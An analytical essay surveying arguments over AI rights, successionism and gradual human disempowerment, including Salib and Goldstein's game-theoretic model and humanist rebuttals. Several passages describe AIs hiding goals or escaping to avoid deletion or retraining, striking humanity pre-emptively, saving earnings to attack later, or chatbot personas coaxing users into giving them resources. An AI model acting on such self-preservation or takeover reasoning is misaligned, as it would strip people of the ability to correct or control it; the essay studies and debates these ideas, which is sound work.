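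When a critic brought this up in 2025, Barnett said he still largely agreed with it but should have distinguished violent from peaceful disempowerment. In a violent takeover, AIs seize power by force against people's wishes, which he considers wrong. In a peaceful one, people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes, and he thinks this will probably be good, or at least neutral. He compares the peaceful kind to immigration, which reduces the natives' share of votes and wealth but may leave everybody better off. An invading army also reduces the natives' share of power, but it takes away their freedom too.

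The distinction is clear at the extremes but hard to apply to the 2023 scenario, which begins with people willingly transferring power and ends with AIs that no longer listen to them. People who freely hand over power at first may later be unable to take it back, in which case they would have consented to the early steps but not to the result.

### Why give rights to an AI?

Barnett's moral case rests on his expectation that future AIs will be moral patients. He draws on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. If that is right, he says, it is hard to be confident that an AI as complex as a human brain has no inner life. He also draws on preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. On this view, an AI with goals would count even if its experiences were nothing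 like ours. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions the common assumption that AI policy should aim above all to prevent human disempowerment. We let human children grow up, gain adult freedoms and perhaps become powerful, and Barnett has also asked why we should deny the same to an AI with a similar kind of mind.

Many effective altruists want to protect AIs from harm, as the law protects children from abuse. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett (2025) argues that this approach treats AIs as passive recipients of care. He wants AIs to be able to act for themselves, and concludes that liberty would safeguard them better than protection would.

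Barnett (2024) makes a practical case for AI rights that doesn't depend on AIs having feelings. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he expects the first AI agents with goals of their own to arrive before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. Companies will be able to shut these agents down or retrain them, so an agent whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to hide them or try to escape. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly.

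Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, people will probably catch it and switch it off, and then it will make no more paperclips. If it can legally own a factory, honest business is the better plan. He adds that people would lose little by granting such rights if AIs turned out to share our goals, because the AIs could give their earnings to people. He would still keep some controls on AIs and would not grant every right they asked for.

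### Why each side would strike first

Barnett draws much of this practical case from a law article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which develops it using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Barnett (2024) recommended an early version of the article in a forum post with the same title and said that it matched many of his own thoughts.

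Their goal is to keep humans alive. Their argument depends only on how AIs behave, so they don't need a view on whether AIs are conscious. Companies already have the rights they propose for AIs, and nobody thinks companies are conscious.

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of defeating humanity. Under current law, such an AI is its maker's property. Suppose it shares 40 percent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent. The company will want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will side with the company. The AI can predict this. If it resists only a little, people will retaliate, so its best option is to disable humanity permanently. People have the same reason to disable a dangerous AI permanently.

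| What happens | Payoffs under current law | Payoffs if AIs can make contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one side attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, after enough trades |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Under current law, if the AIs leave people alone, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. People do better by attacking in both cases, and the AIs can reason the same way. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

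Threatening to punish AIs doesn't deter them if they already expect to be deleted. A law against deleting AIs helps only if the payoffs fall in the right range. In one version, people force the AIs to work for them and get a payoff of 3,500, while the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and would get 1,000 by rebelling. This arrangement is stable, but if obeying were worth only 900, the AIs would rebel. In the same version, if people stopped exploiting the AIs and left them alone, the AIs would do best by attacking.

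### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small bargain. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up.

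In the model, each side can gain more from long-term trade than from a successful attack. An attack yields 5,000 but can happen only once. Each bargain yields only 3 to each side, but trade can continue, and after 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001.

Even with contracts available, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wants. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. By giving up the chance to take everything these AIs produce, people would show that they meant to cooperate.

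Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human groups that commerce reduces conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These are good reasons to think that commerce calms conflict between human groups, but they are weaker evidence about a conflict in which one side can copy itself and may soon not need the other's work.

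### How long the trade would have to last

The argument requires both sides to expect a great deal of future trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains are needed. That is true only if the discount is mild. If each bargain counts for 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of them is worth only 5,000, and with a steeper discount, peace never becomes worth as much as attacking. A 0.06 percent chance after every bargain that trade will stop for good has the same effect. The exact figure matters little because the payoffs are invented, but an AI that expects people to become useless soon has much less reason to keep the peace.

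The worked example has a similar weakness. It runs for three rounds, and each side earns 4 per round by trading, for a total of 12. An attacker gets 10 in total no matter when it attacks, so it apparently loses whatever it has already earned. If it could keep those earnings, it could trade for two rounds, attack in the third and finish with 18. People worry about an AI that saves its wages and attacks later, and the example rules this out by assumption.

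Salib and Goldstein argue that trade between humans and AIs could last a long time because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 of legal work, so she hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300. An AI that is better than humans at everything might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, because its own computing time is too valuable to spend on the job.

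Whether an AI gains by hiring people depends on what it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by hiring them. But if energy is the bottleneck, keeping a human worker alive uses up energy the AI needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to seize the power supply and let people starve. They say AI rights will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out.

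Salib and Goldstein also accept that the rights could make matters worse. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared war or needed trade. One reader of an early version thought we would be in exactly this situation. The two therefore propose attaching duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or invest in political influence, they could improve themselves only under human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. People could also build a system to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI that attacked us would always lose something it valued.

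Salib and Goldstein would probably refuse AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, because each would make people less safe. Barnett wants AIs eventually to have many of the rights that human adults have. They also differ from him over taking rights away. They think people could override AI rights if safety required it, and that this would be less morally serious than overriding human rights. That makes their proposal safer for people but weakens the promise to the AIs. A researcher who works on controlling AIs similarly told Barnett that governments sometimes confiscate property and that a misaligned AI would be an unsympathetic victim.

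### AIs that break the law anyway

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* thought that Barnett had mistaken a symptom for the cause, because AIs will look for ways to cheat whenever they want something that other people don't want them to have, whatever the law allows. The commenter compared giving AIs property so that they needn't deceive us to giving burglars our money so that they needn't sneak around at night.

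Barnett replied that people also want different things and mostly live together in peace. He said scholars attribute war to failures to reach a bargain, not simply to differences in values. He expects few AIs to value theft for its own sake, though rights would not restrain those that did.

The commenter answered that most people have a strong desire to fit in, and that our laws depend on this desire more than Barnett realises. A selfish AI might secretly release a virus if doing so would double its wealth, even with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. It couldn't bargain instead, because asking for something in return for not releasing the virus would be blackmail.

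This is a strong reply to the claim that rights would end the arms race between AIs and the people watching them, but a weaker reply to the claim that rights would help. The paperclip maker with a legal factory still has more to lose than one that expects to be deleted tomorrow. How much more depends on how good the police are, so rights can't replace monitoring AIs and giving them decent goals.

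### Losing everything lawfully

One reader asked Barnett about a case in which AIs, without attacking anyone or breaking any law, buy up farmland and use it for something else until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Critch's smelter, which outbids a farm for river water, does the same kind of damage, but in the reader's case the buyers are AIs spending their own money.

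Barnett answered that mass destitution and death would be bad whether humans or AIs caused them, but he didn't expect them. He said automation should create so much wealth that providing for every human will be easy. People could live on interest, dividends, sales of their assets, government welfare, charity and help from relatives. Some would still work in jobs such as childcare, where customers prefer a human. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which makes an economic case for AI property and contract rights, suggests that people in 2100 could look back on us as people in 1975 looked back on 1800.

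Barnett is right about the arithmetic. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, a 5 percent tax would raise the equivalent of half of what the world now produces. The difficulty is political, because somebody would have to impose that tax and keep collecting it from AIs that were more capable than anyone else on Earth.

The reader replied that ordinary people now have some bargaining power because companies need them as workers and customers. They would lose it in a society where more than 90 percent of people needed welfare or charity to survive, and the reader did not trust our politics to cope. The reader also thought that the jobs in which people prefer a human would be negligible in number compared with the people who need work. Cheap goods alone don't solve this. If the price of a year's food falls from $3,000 to $300, a person with no income still can't buy it, and land may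 become more expensive as AIs bid for it.

AI rights could also shrink one of the incomes on Barnett's list. When an AI is property, its earnings go to its owners, and some reach ordinary people through dividends and pensions, but an AI that owned its own labour would keep its wages. People could still earn money by renting it computers or land, and governments could tax it, though this taxpayer might have no human relatives or loyalties. However, keeping AIs as property wouldn't save the farmland, because their owners could buy it instead, and there might be very few owners.

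Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AIs replace people, that dependence weakens. Losses in one area can also spread to others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence the law. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this process from the widespread use of AI, through the loss of paying jobs, to people being unable to afford basic necessities.

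Another participant in the discussion with Barnett thought that rulers' treatment of ordinary people depends on their military usefulness rather than their labour, since rulers have always needed that labour and have usually treated the masses badly anyway. On this account, ordinary people's lives improved when firearms made mass armies useful, and will get worse again when AI weapons make those armies useless. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument replied that economic power can be turned into military power, since a state that doesn't depend on its people's taxes can hire mercenaries to suppress them. On either view, Barnett's peaceful transfer looks less secure, because people could lose the means to resist before anybody mistreated them.

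Retired people can't bargain with their labor, and foreign companies can't vote, yet most governments respect their property. But retired people have votes and children, and foreign companies have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein say a government that taxed foreigners into ruin would lose the benefits of trading with them. AIs might respect human property for a related reason, if they relied on the same courts to protect their own. Still, a person with no savings in an automated economy might have only the vote, which would carry less influence if AIs ran the government.

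*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is open to some doubt, because riots, new laws or a collapse in consumer spending could slow the building of AI long before most people were destitute. A smooth loss of power is therefore less likely, but if society stopped it by breaking down, the peaceful transition Barnett wants would not have happened either.

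Barnett has recently compared the arrival of AI to that of farming, which he thinks was worth it despite enormous harm. He expects AI to do less harm. His critics can also use the comparison, because the people who lost their hunting grounds to farming were often not the ones who gained most from it.

### What evidence would decide it

Experiments could test whether rights make AIs more honest. Researchers could give some AI agents property and enforceable contracts in a simulated economy, give others nothing, and then offer both groups chances to cheat. If Barnett is right, the agents with property will cheat less and admit more often that their goals differ from their owners'. If his critic is right, both groups will cheat whenever they think nobody can catch them. The agents would have to believe the payments were real, which is hard to arrange while no court would enforce them.

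Wages and prices would show whether comparative advantage was protecting people. Displaced workers would need jobs that AIs leave to people and that pay enough to live on. If chips stayed scarce while food, land and electricity became cheaper relative to wages, Salib and Goldstein's hopeful case would look right. If AIs and their owners were outbidding households for power and land, people would be competing with AIs for what they need to survive.

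It is harder to find out whether governments will provide for people they don't need. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Some share the money widely, and others spend it on a small elite and an army. A better test would be to give everyone a legal claim on income from AI before AIs gain the right to own property, and see whether that claim survives as human labour loses its value. If legislatures cut the payments once most voters had no paid work, the farmland objection would be hard to answer.

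## The case for taking humanity's side

Nina Panickssery thinks AI is fairly unlikely to kill everyone, but she objects to choosing an AI successor over our own descendants, however good it turns out to be. Neither a successor as wise and happy as the one Faggella hopes for nor a secure income for every human would satisfy her.

### A preference for one's own kind

Panickssery's argument against successionists starts from her preference for her own family over strangers with similar qualities. She would not have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about humanity. Successionists usually respond by asking why anything valuable should have to be made of meat. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but thinks the question misses the point because her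 argument does not use one.

Panickssery concedes most of what successionists usually argue for: artificial minds could have rich lives, and a world of them might contain more total happiness than a human one. Panickssery denies only that people have to choose the world with the most happiness. A father, for example, can pay for his daughter's operation instead of a stranger's without believing that her life is objectively worth more.

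She does not expect everyone to share her particular attachments. She values her own family more than other people's, but would find it odd to tell them to value hers more than their own. Families can still agree that each may favour its own, and she similarly expects most people to agree that they want their species to exist.

Panickssery says that biology gave her this preference for humans. One reader objected by describing an inborn urge to hurt opponents, which they had worked hard to suppress. Another answered that some urges undermine everything else we want, while others we can keep while giving up little. But a preference for humans can also mean giving up a lot, if it leaves no room for other kinds of mind that would have been happy.

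The preference therefore needs better support than its origin. People who reflect on their desires often wish they didn't want revenge, but rarely wish they didn't love their children. If favouring humanity also survives reflection, it is about as well justified as any basic attachment. But it might not. One reader thought most people might eventually regard having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse, because the child would suffer more than necessary. An AI that faithfully served that majority would be a threat to Panickssery.

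### Chimpanzees and llamas

Panickssery would accept a slow improvement of human beings that never "replaces" anybody at a particular moment. She compares this to our evolution from chimpanzees (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She then imagines that the chimpanzees had been raising llamas for meat, and that the llamas became very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees, and took over the planet.

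The llamas might be nicer than we are, but the chimpanzees would have no descendants, and that is the loss Panickssery cares about. Her requirement that each generation endorse the next matters less in this comparison, because no ape ever endorsed the arrival of humans, and natural selection worked partly by killing the apes less suited to their surroundings. Endorsement matters more for the future, when parents could give it or refuse it.

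If evolution was acceptable, a very fast and accurate simulation of it might be too. Panickssery thinks it might be, if someone uploaded her family to a computer, the simulation had no bugs, and every generation in between lived a full and equally real life. She insists on the last condition because she values her children for themselves, not for their capacity to produce grandchildren. She is unsure about editing her own genes one by one until she became her own remote descendant, but might accept it if she could reflect on each step and approve it. Her view therefore doesn't require her descendants to be biological. She adds that most alignment researchers are thinking of building something very different.

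### A forest of plastic trees

Laine's essay on No Set Gauge explains why it is risky to reduce what you love to a list of good qualities. In its example, you are walking through a forest when a stranger offers you a forestier one, with plastic plants and drones for birds. You say you prefer real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The stranger promises artificial plants that do all of this even more, and calls you a backward hominid for hesitating.

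The stranger has treated your answer as a complete specification, when it was only the part you could put into words. Laine thinks the same mistake would be worse with happiness, love or meaning. Showing that people who tried the improved version kept choosing it wouldn't help, because someone force-fed enough fentanyl might keep choosing fentanyl.

One reader thought the parable was unfair because plastic plants are obviously worse. The reader described a forest that might be better, with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, peaches and walnuts to pick, glowing mushrooms to see by at night, and bears that never attacked anyone. They also pointed out that loggers have cut down most American forests several times in the last few centuries. The woods that people now defend as real have smaller trees and fewer species than the woods of 500 years ago.

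This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing could improve on what we have. But the reader would not want the new forest to replace every other forest on Earth, because variety has value. The reader could walk through it, compare it with the old ones, and decide how many of each to keep. If humanity were replaced, no human could make that comparison. The parable is therefore a better argument against cutting down the old forest than against planting a new one.

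In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more general reason for keeping the old forest. He defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. He thought there was some reason not to destroy a good thing even to replace it with a slightly better one, because the existing thing deserves care for its own sake and not just for the amount of value it holds. He did not think this bias should always prevail. His argument is useful to Panickssery because it doesn't rely on kinship, so even a Martian would have a reason to want humanity preserved. It is less useful for deciding who should be alive in ten thousand years, since none of those people exist yet. If conscious AIs come to exist, the argument will also be a reason to preserve them.

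Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asked how you would feel if you knew everyone else would die thirty days after you. He thought many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless, and concluded that we depend on future people more than we realise. AI successors would only partly fill the role of those people, because they might enjoy a mathematician's theorems but would have no use for a cancer drug.

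### Valuable to whom?

At Faggella's New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Sigal Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," the researcher said, "I'm okay with it." Samuel replied in Vox that there is no cosmic level. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

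Samuel wants a humanism in which we ask what we want our species to become, and use the answer to decide which technologies to embrace and which to refuse. People could then choose to change a great deal without having to give up their place to something better. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* calls on people to "remain profoundly human", which Samuel takes to mean using technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species. Samuel finds that inadequate because humans have never stopped changing. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now changing our attention. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, has since called for humanists to take the lead on AI, partly because effective altruists are too open to handing the future to it.

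The claim that value is always value to someone defeats the argument that humans must give way to AI because the universe would prefer it. But the claim doesn't show that humans should come first, because a conscious AI's life would be valuable to the AI, which could defend itself in Samuel's own words.

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) argued that people can put human beings first because humans are more important to us, without thinking that humans are more important in any absolute sense. People once thought that humanity mattered to the cosmos, either as its finest creation or as a race of sinners whose fall concerned God. Many now feel that we are insignificant, but Williams thought this makes the same mistake, since it still measures us on a cosmic scale of importance that he believed does not exist.

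Williams's critics say that being human can't matter in itself, and that what matters must be some quality such as self-awareness or rationality. Williams asked why those qualities should count. If they count because we value them, then being human counts too, because we also value human beings. If the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are again relying on a cosmic scale of value. Faggella's flame of consciousness raises the same question, because its defenders have to explain to whom a brighter flame matters.

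One possible reply to Williams is that pain is bad for whoever feels it, regardless of any cosmic point of view. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu gave roughly this reply in an essay about what we would owe to posthuman beings. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, points out that if there are reasons of this kind, there might equally be one for humans to care about humanity. However, rejecting the cosmic point of view is not enough to prove Williams right. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people can also judge from an entirely human point of view that humans are not more important than other animals.

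Williams also made an argument about the impartial observer whom some moral philosophers treat as a guide. He said that if you really took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, it would be an unendurable nightmare and you would want to annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Peter Singer both replied that a proper observer would also count the happiness. Grau doubts that any sane person could feel that much suffering and find much comfort in the happiness. Savulescu and Singer seem to me to have the stronger position on only one point, which is that a calculation can be correct even if nobody could bear to feel everything it counts.

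Williams made a stronger argument when he said that nobody can care equally about all suffering and stay sane, which is enough to permit some partiality.

### Is it like racism?

Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he credited it to Richard Ryder, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts. Singer was defending animals, whereas Larry Page reportedly used the word against Musk on behalf of digital minds that did not yet exist. Page's charge is weaker because a mind that nobody has built has not been wronged, as a caged pig has. The charge will become more serious if AIs come to have interests that people ignore.

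Musk accepted the label at the time, but his loyalties now look less certain. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. He did not say in the post what would happen to people after the handover. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus found this terrifying.

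If "because they're human" is a good reason to favour someone, it is fair to ask why "because they're white" is not. Williams answered that racists have seldom relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they lied about other people's intelligence or morals. By contrast, when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without needing to know anything else about them. Savulescu objected, rightly, that this is an accident of history and that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Such a racist would be no better than the usual kind. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices actually work, and had admitted that the difference didn't prove his case.

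Williams also observed that animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, whereas the victims of racism and sexism can and did. This defence will not work against an AI that can argue. Williams saw the difficulty. He wrote that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

A better answer is that loyalty justifies some acts but not others. People may spend their savings on their own children, but they may not rob the neighbours' children to do it. Racists deny outsiders what is owed to everyone. People who refuse to be replaced don't do that, but people who tortured conscious AIs for convenience would. Grau accepts a similar limit. He thinks that being human can count morally without settling how much it counts, and that an animal could sometimes have a status equal to a human's or higher. This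 answers the worry about racism only for humanists who accept that they would have duties to other minds.

Savulescu also called species an arbitrary boundary, since it depends on genes and on who can breed with whom. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind much, and he took this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees about the reaction but thinks we would still count our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it also makes it harder to say why an AI that had lived among us for long enough could never count as human.

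### Benevolent aliens

Williams tested his view by imagining aliens who are harder to refuse than Alexander's invading fleet. They are reasonable, kind and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Williams expected utilitarians to collaborate with them. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", and he thought everyone would understand its appeal because loyalty to our species is an ethical idea we already have.

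Singer accepted the challenge. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find removing us to be the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if one did, he said, we should reject the tribal instinct and side with what is right. That condition is much stricter than anything Faggella asks for, since preventing great misery is different from adding bliss to an already tolerable world. Savulescu said that people could resist out of self-interest, though he allowed that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau fairly objects that self-interest doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be morally right.

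People now discuss the same case with an AI in place of the aliens. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes Scott Alexander as arguing that if we had a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. One reader told Panickssery that she had little to fear from a well-aligned AI, because it would start from a world that already has people in it and would replace them only if that was the right thing to do. That reassures only someone willing to accept the AI's verdict. Panickssery wants her descendants to exist, and the best possible arrangement of the universe might not include them.

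### Successors people could love

Human love extends well beyond relatives. One reader, who was not a successionist, suggested that the wiser successionists may be imagining a being they would love as much as a grandchild. Before accepting a successor, the reader would want to meet it and feel the joy of watching a child play and learn.

Panickssery can agree with nearly all of this. Parents who adopt a child love someone who is not their kin, but they don't get rid of their other children to make room. If people came to love AIs, that would be a reason to welcome the AIs into the family. It would be a reason for succession only if people freely decided to have no other descendants and were sure that the AI had not been designed to win their affection.

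### Your slice of the universe

Laine's remedy for successionism is "a certain territoriality". In Laine's view, you are allowed to protect yourself, to own your part of the universe and defend it, and to have goals simply because you have them. You don't need to keep apologising just because something else could make better use of your carbon atoms.

One reader objected that the founders of AI companies also have goals, and may ignore Laine's arguments as freely as Laine ignores theirs. A powerful AI they built could then claim the whole universe on the same principle. The reader thought this amounted to "might makes right", with humans relying on the advantage of being here first.

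A right to defend your own slice doesn't include a right to take everyone else's, which partly answers the objection. A company that puts the whole world at risk has gone beyond its own territory, and so has an AI that seizes the universe. But the reader also pointed out that people could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. Territoriality permits people to resist that too, for instance by voting for limits on what AIs can own. It doesn't determine where a fair limit would be, though, and an AI with interests of its own would presumably be entitled to a slice as well.

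One of Panickssery's readers proposed dividing the universe between people with ordinary values, who want their friends and families to flourish in biological bodies, and people who want to maximise value impartially. The first group would get everything within a billion light years, and the second would get the rest. Another reader replied that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for somebody else's small chance of utopia. The division would be worth little to them if they might not survive the attempt to reach it.

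### Who counts as "us"

One of Laine's readers felt no more attached to a human civilisation ten thousand years from now than to one of posthuman AIs. The reader thought neither would be "us" and did not expect either to be closer than the other to their present values. Somebody asked whether they would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot. The reader answered that they had no plans for children and preferred to work on other things, including robots, but did not think existing robots were conscious or generally better than babies.

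Genetics partly supports this reader's view. A child gets on average half its genes from each parent, so a given ancestor's expected share of a descendant's genes falls to about a tenth of one percent after ten generations, and ten thousand years is roughly four hundred generations. If Panickssery's distant descendants are hers, it is mainly because an unbroken line of parents will have loved and raised their children, not because those descendants will resemble her.

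Other people draw the boundary by continuity of mind. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that most Silicon Valley futurists want posthumans to take over from our biological species, but as "extensions of us", by merging with machines or uploading their minds. These futurists could share Panickssery's dislike of being replaced and still welcome a future with no biological humans.

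No argument on either side seems likely to settle this. Grau traces the dispute over Williams to a similar clash between philosophers who will revise their attachments to fit a theory and those who trust their attachments more than the theory. He doubts it will ever be fully resolved. But the disagreement is about people in the remote future. Even the reader who cared nothing for distant descendants wanted to go on living, and anyone who proposes to replace humanity this century has to justify it to people who are already alive.

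## The charge of motivated reasoning

Jan Kulveit doubts that the arguments people give for succession explain why they believe in it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests that the view spreads mainly because it makes a frightening subject easier to think about. Kulveit focuses on how the view spreads rather than whether it is true, but also calls it false and dangerous, and says it gives moral cover to what people would otherwise recognise as evil.

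Kulveit treats successionism as a meme, meaning an idea that passes from person to person and changes along the way, roughly as a gene does. Kulveit asks under what conditions successionism takes hold and what helps it spread.

### Five tensions

The charge is based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Kulveit describes it in terms of predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. A person's models of the world can also contradict one another, and an idea that removes the contradiction is attractive whether or not it is accurate. One reader thought the conflict was really between a prediction and a wish, since people want to be the hero of the story but don't exactly predict that they will be. The rest of the explanation does not depend on this distinction.

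Kulveit lists five tensions that AI creates:

- Most people who build AI know the argument that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good.
- Becoming obsolete is sad. People value their skills and achievements, and AI may make both seem unimportant.
- A catastrophe that leaves nothing of value behind is dreadful to think about, so people look for reasons to play it down or see it differently.
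- People like to be on the winning side of history, which makes it uncomfortable to resist something that looks inevitable.
- A few centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and warnings about AI contradict this.

Kulveit expects the discomfort to grow as AGI gets closer, and to be worst among people who are socially close to those building it.

### How a comforting story wins

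People constantly recombine old ideas, and most of the combinations never spread. Kulveit thinks that when many people share the same discomfort, a combination that relieves it will eventually catch on, without anyone having designed it. For someone who works on AI, the ideal story would be one in which they are a hero, they are on the right side of history and the future is good. Successionism provides all three. An engineer who believes that the machine that replaces us will be magnificent no longer has to see building it as gambling with everyone's lives.

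Kulveit mentions several more popular beliefs that offer the same comfort: that the risk is low, that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first, and that people have to work near the frontier to make AI safe. Kulveit accepts that successionism is a less common result. The theory therefore plausibly explains why some comforting story would spread, but not why anyone would choose the one in which humanity may end. An engineer who wants reassurance can more easily decide that the risk is small. Successionism may appeal to people who find the risk too obvious to deny, but Kulveit doesn't make that prediction.

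Kulveit identifies four groups of ideas that successionists reuse. The first makes humanity look worse, so its loss seems less tragic. Faggella, for example, wrote on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Some environmentalists' guilt about what people have done to other species can also turn into a feeling that replacement would be fair.

The second group raises the standing of the successor. Many people grew up admiring the heroes of the civil rights movement, so they take a charge of bigotry against digital minds seriously. Kulveit also includes in this group the comparison of AIs to children and a passage by a founder of effective accelerationism who writes as Beff Jezos. Jezos wrote that physics favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and that the movement should help this along. But a physical tendency is a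 poor reason to act, since it gives nobody a duty to advance it.

The third group consists of claims that succession is inevitable. The fourth celebrates power and the strong replacing the weak. Kulveit's example is Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which adapts lines by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Kulveit thinks people are so used to fascists as cartoon villains that they no longer recognise fascist ideas in modern language. But an idea's ancestry is weak evidence for or against it, whether the idea is an argument for AI rights that resembles one for civil rights or a love of technology that Marinetti shared.

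### Chatbots as carriers

AIs can now spread these ideas too. Kulveit points out that a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and forms a close bond with its user may persuade that user to protect it and give it resources. Such personas tend to multiply where nobody moderates them. But companies want their assistants to seem harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit expects chatbots to spread mostly milder ideas, such as partnership between humans and AIs or the moral standing of AIs, and says the overall effect is unclear.

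Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's stated opinions drift toward whatever it has just argued. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) defend their finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed its attitudes after writing essays for or against Vladimir Putin. The change was larger when the model had ostensibly chosen its side. Their critics called this a "context window effect", meaning roughly that the model was continuing from the earlier text. Lehr and colleagues reject that explanation, but they say the model only mimics human dissonance and that the result is no sign of sentience.

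Kulveit's theory doesn't depend on who is right about this, because a chatbot can pass on an opinion regardless of what produced it. But an opinion that disappears when the conversation ends will not spread far unless users repeat it elsewhere.

### San Francisco, procedures and mathematics

In an essay on No Set Gauge, Laine looks for the source of successionism's appeal in the culture around AI companies, beginning with San Francisco. Human things there often look broken, from the people living on the streets to the local government, while the driverless cars and the scenery look wonderful. Someone inclined to generalise from this contrast might conclude that people need replacing. Laine also thinks that most of the city's subcultures have a narrow idea of what is valuable, such as pure intellect or pleasure.

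A second influence is what Laine calls bureaucratic safetyism, the habit of trusting procedures more than anyone's judgement. When something goes wrong, officials can usually escape blame by showing that they followed the procedure, but not by saying that they trusted a good friend. Letting an AI decide everything is the last step in this direction, because a person who obeys the machine has made no choice to answer for.

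Laine considers reverence for mathematics the deepest influence, and calls it neo-Pythagoreanism after the ancient cult that saw number behind everything. A mathematically gifted child finds that mathematics makes sense in a way that people don't. It brings prizes, then a career, and then power over the physical world. After twenty years, it can seem natural to look for goodness in abstractions too. Laine admits to feeling this attraction, but answers with David Hume's point that we cannot derive how the world ought to be from facts about how it is. A mathematician's delight in a proof is also evidence only that the delight is valuable, not that a proof would have value with nobody there to enjoy it.

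Sigal Samuel traces successionism to religion. Vox describes a podcast episode with Samuel as partly about how successionism borrows old ideas of salvation and transcendence.

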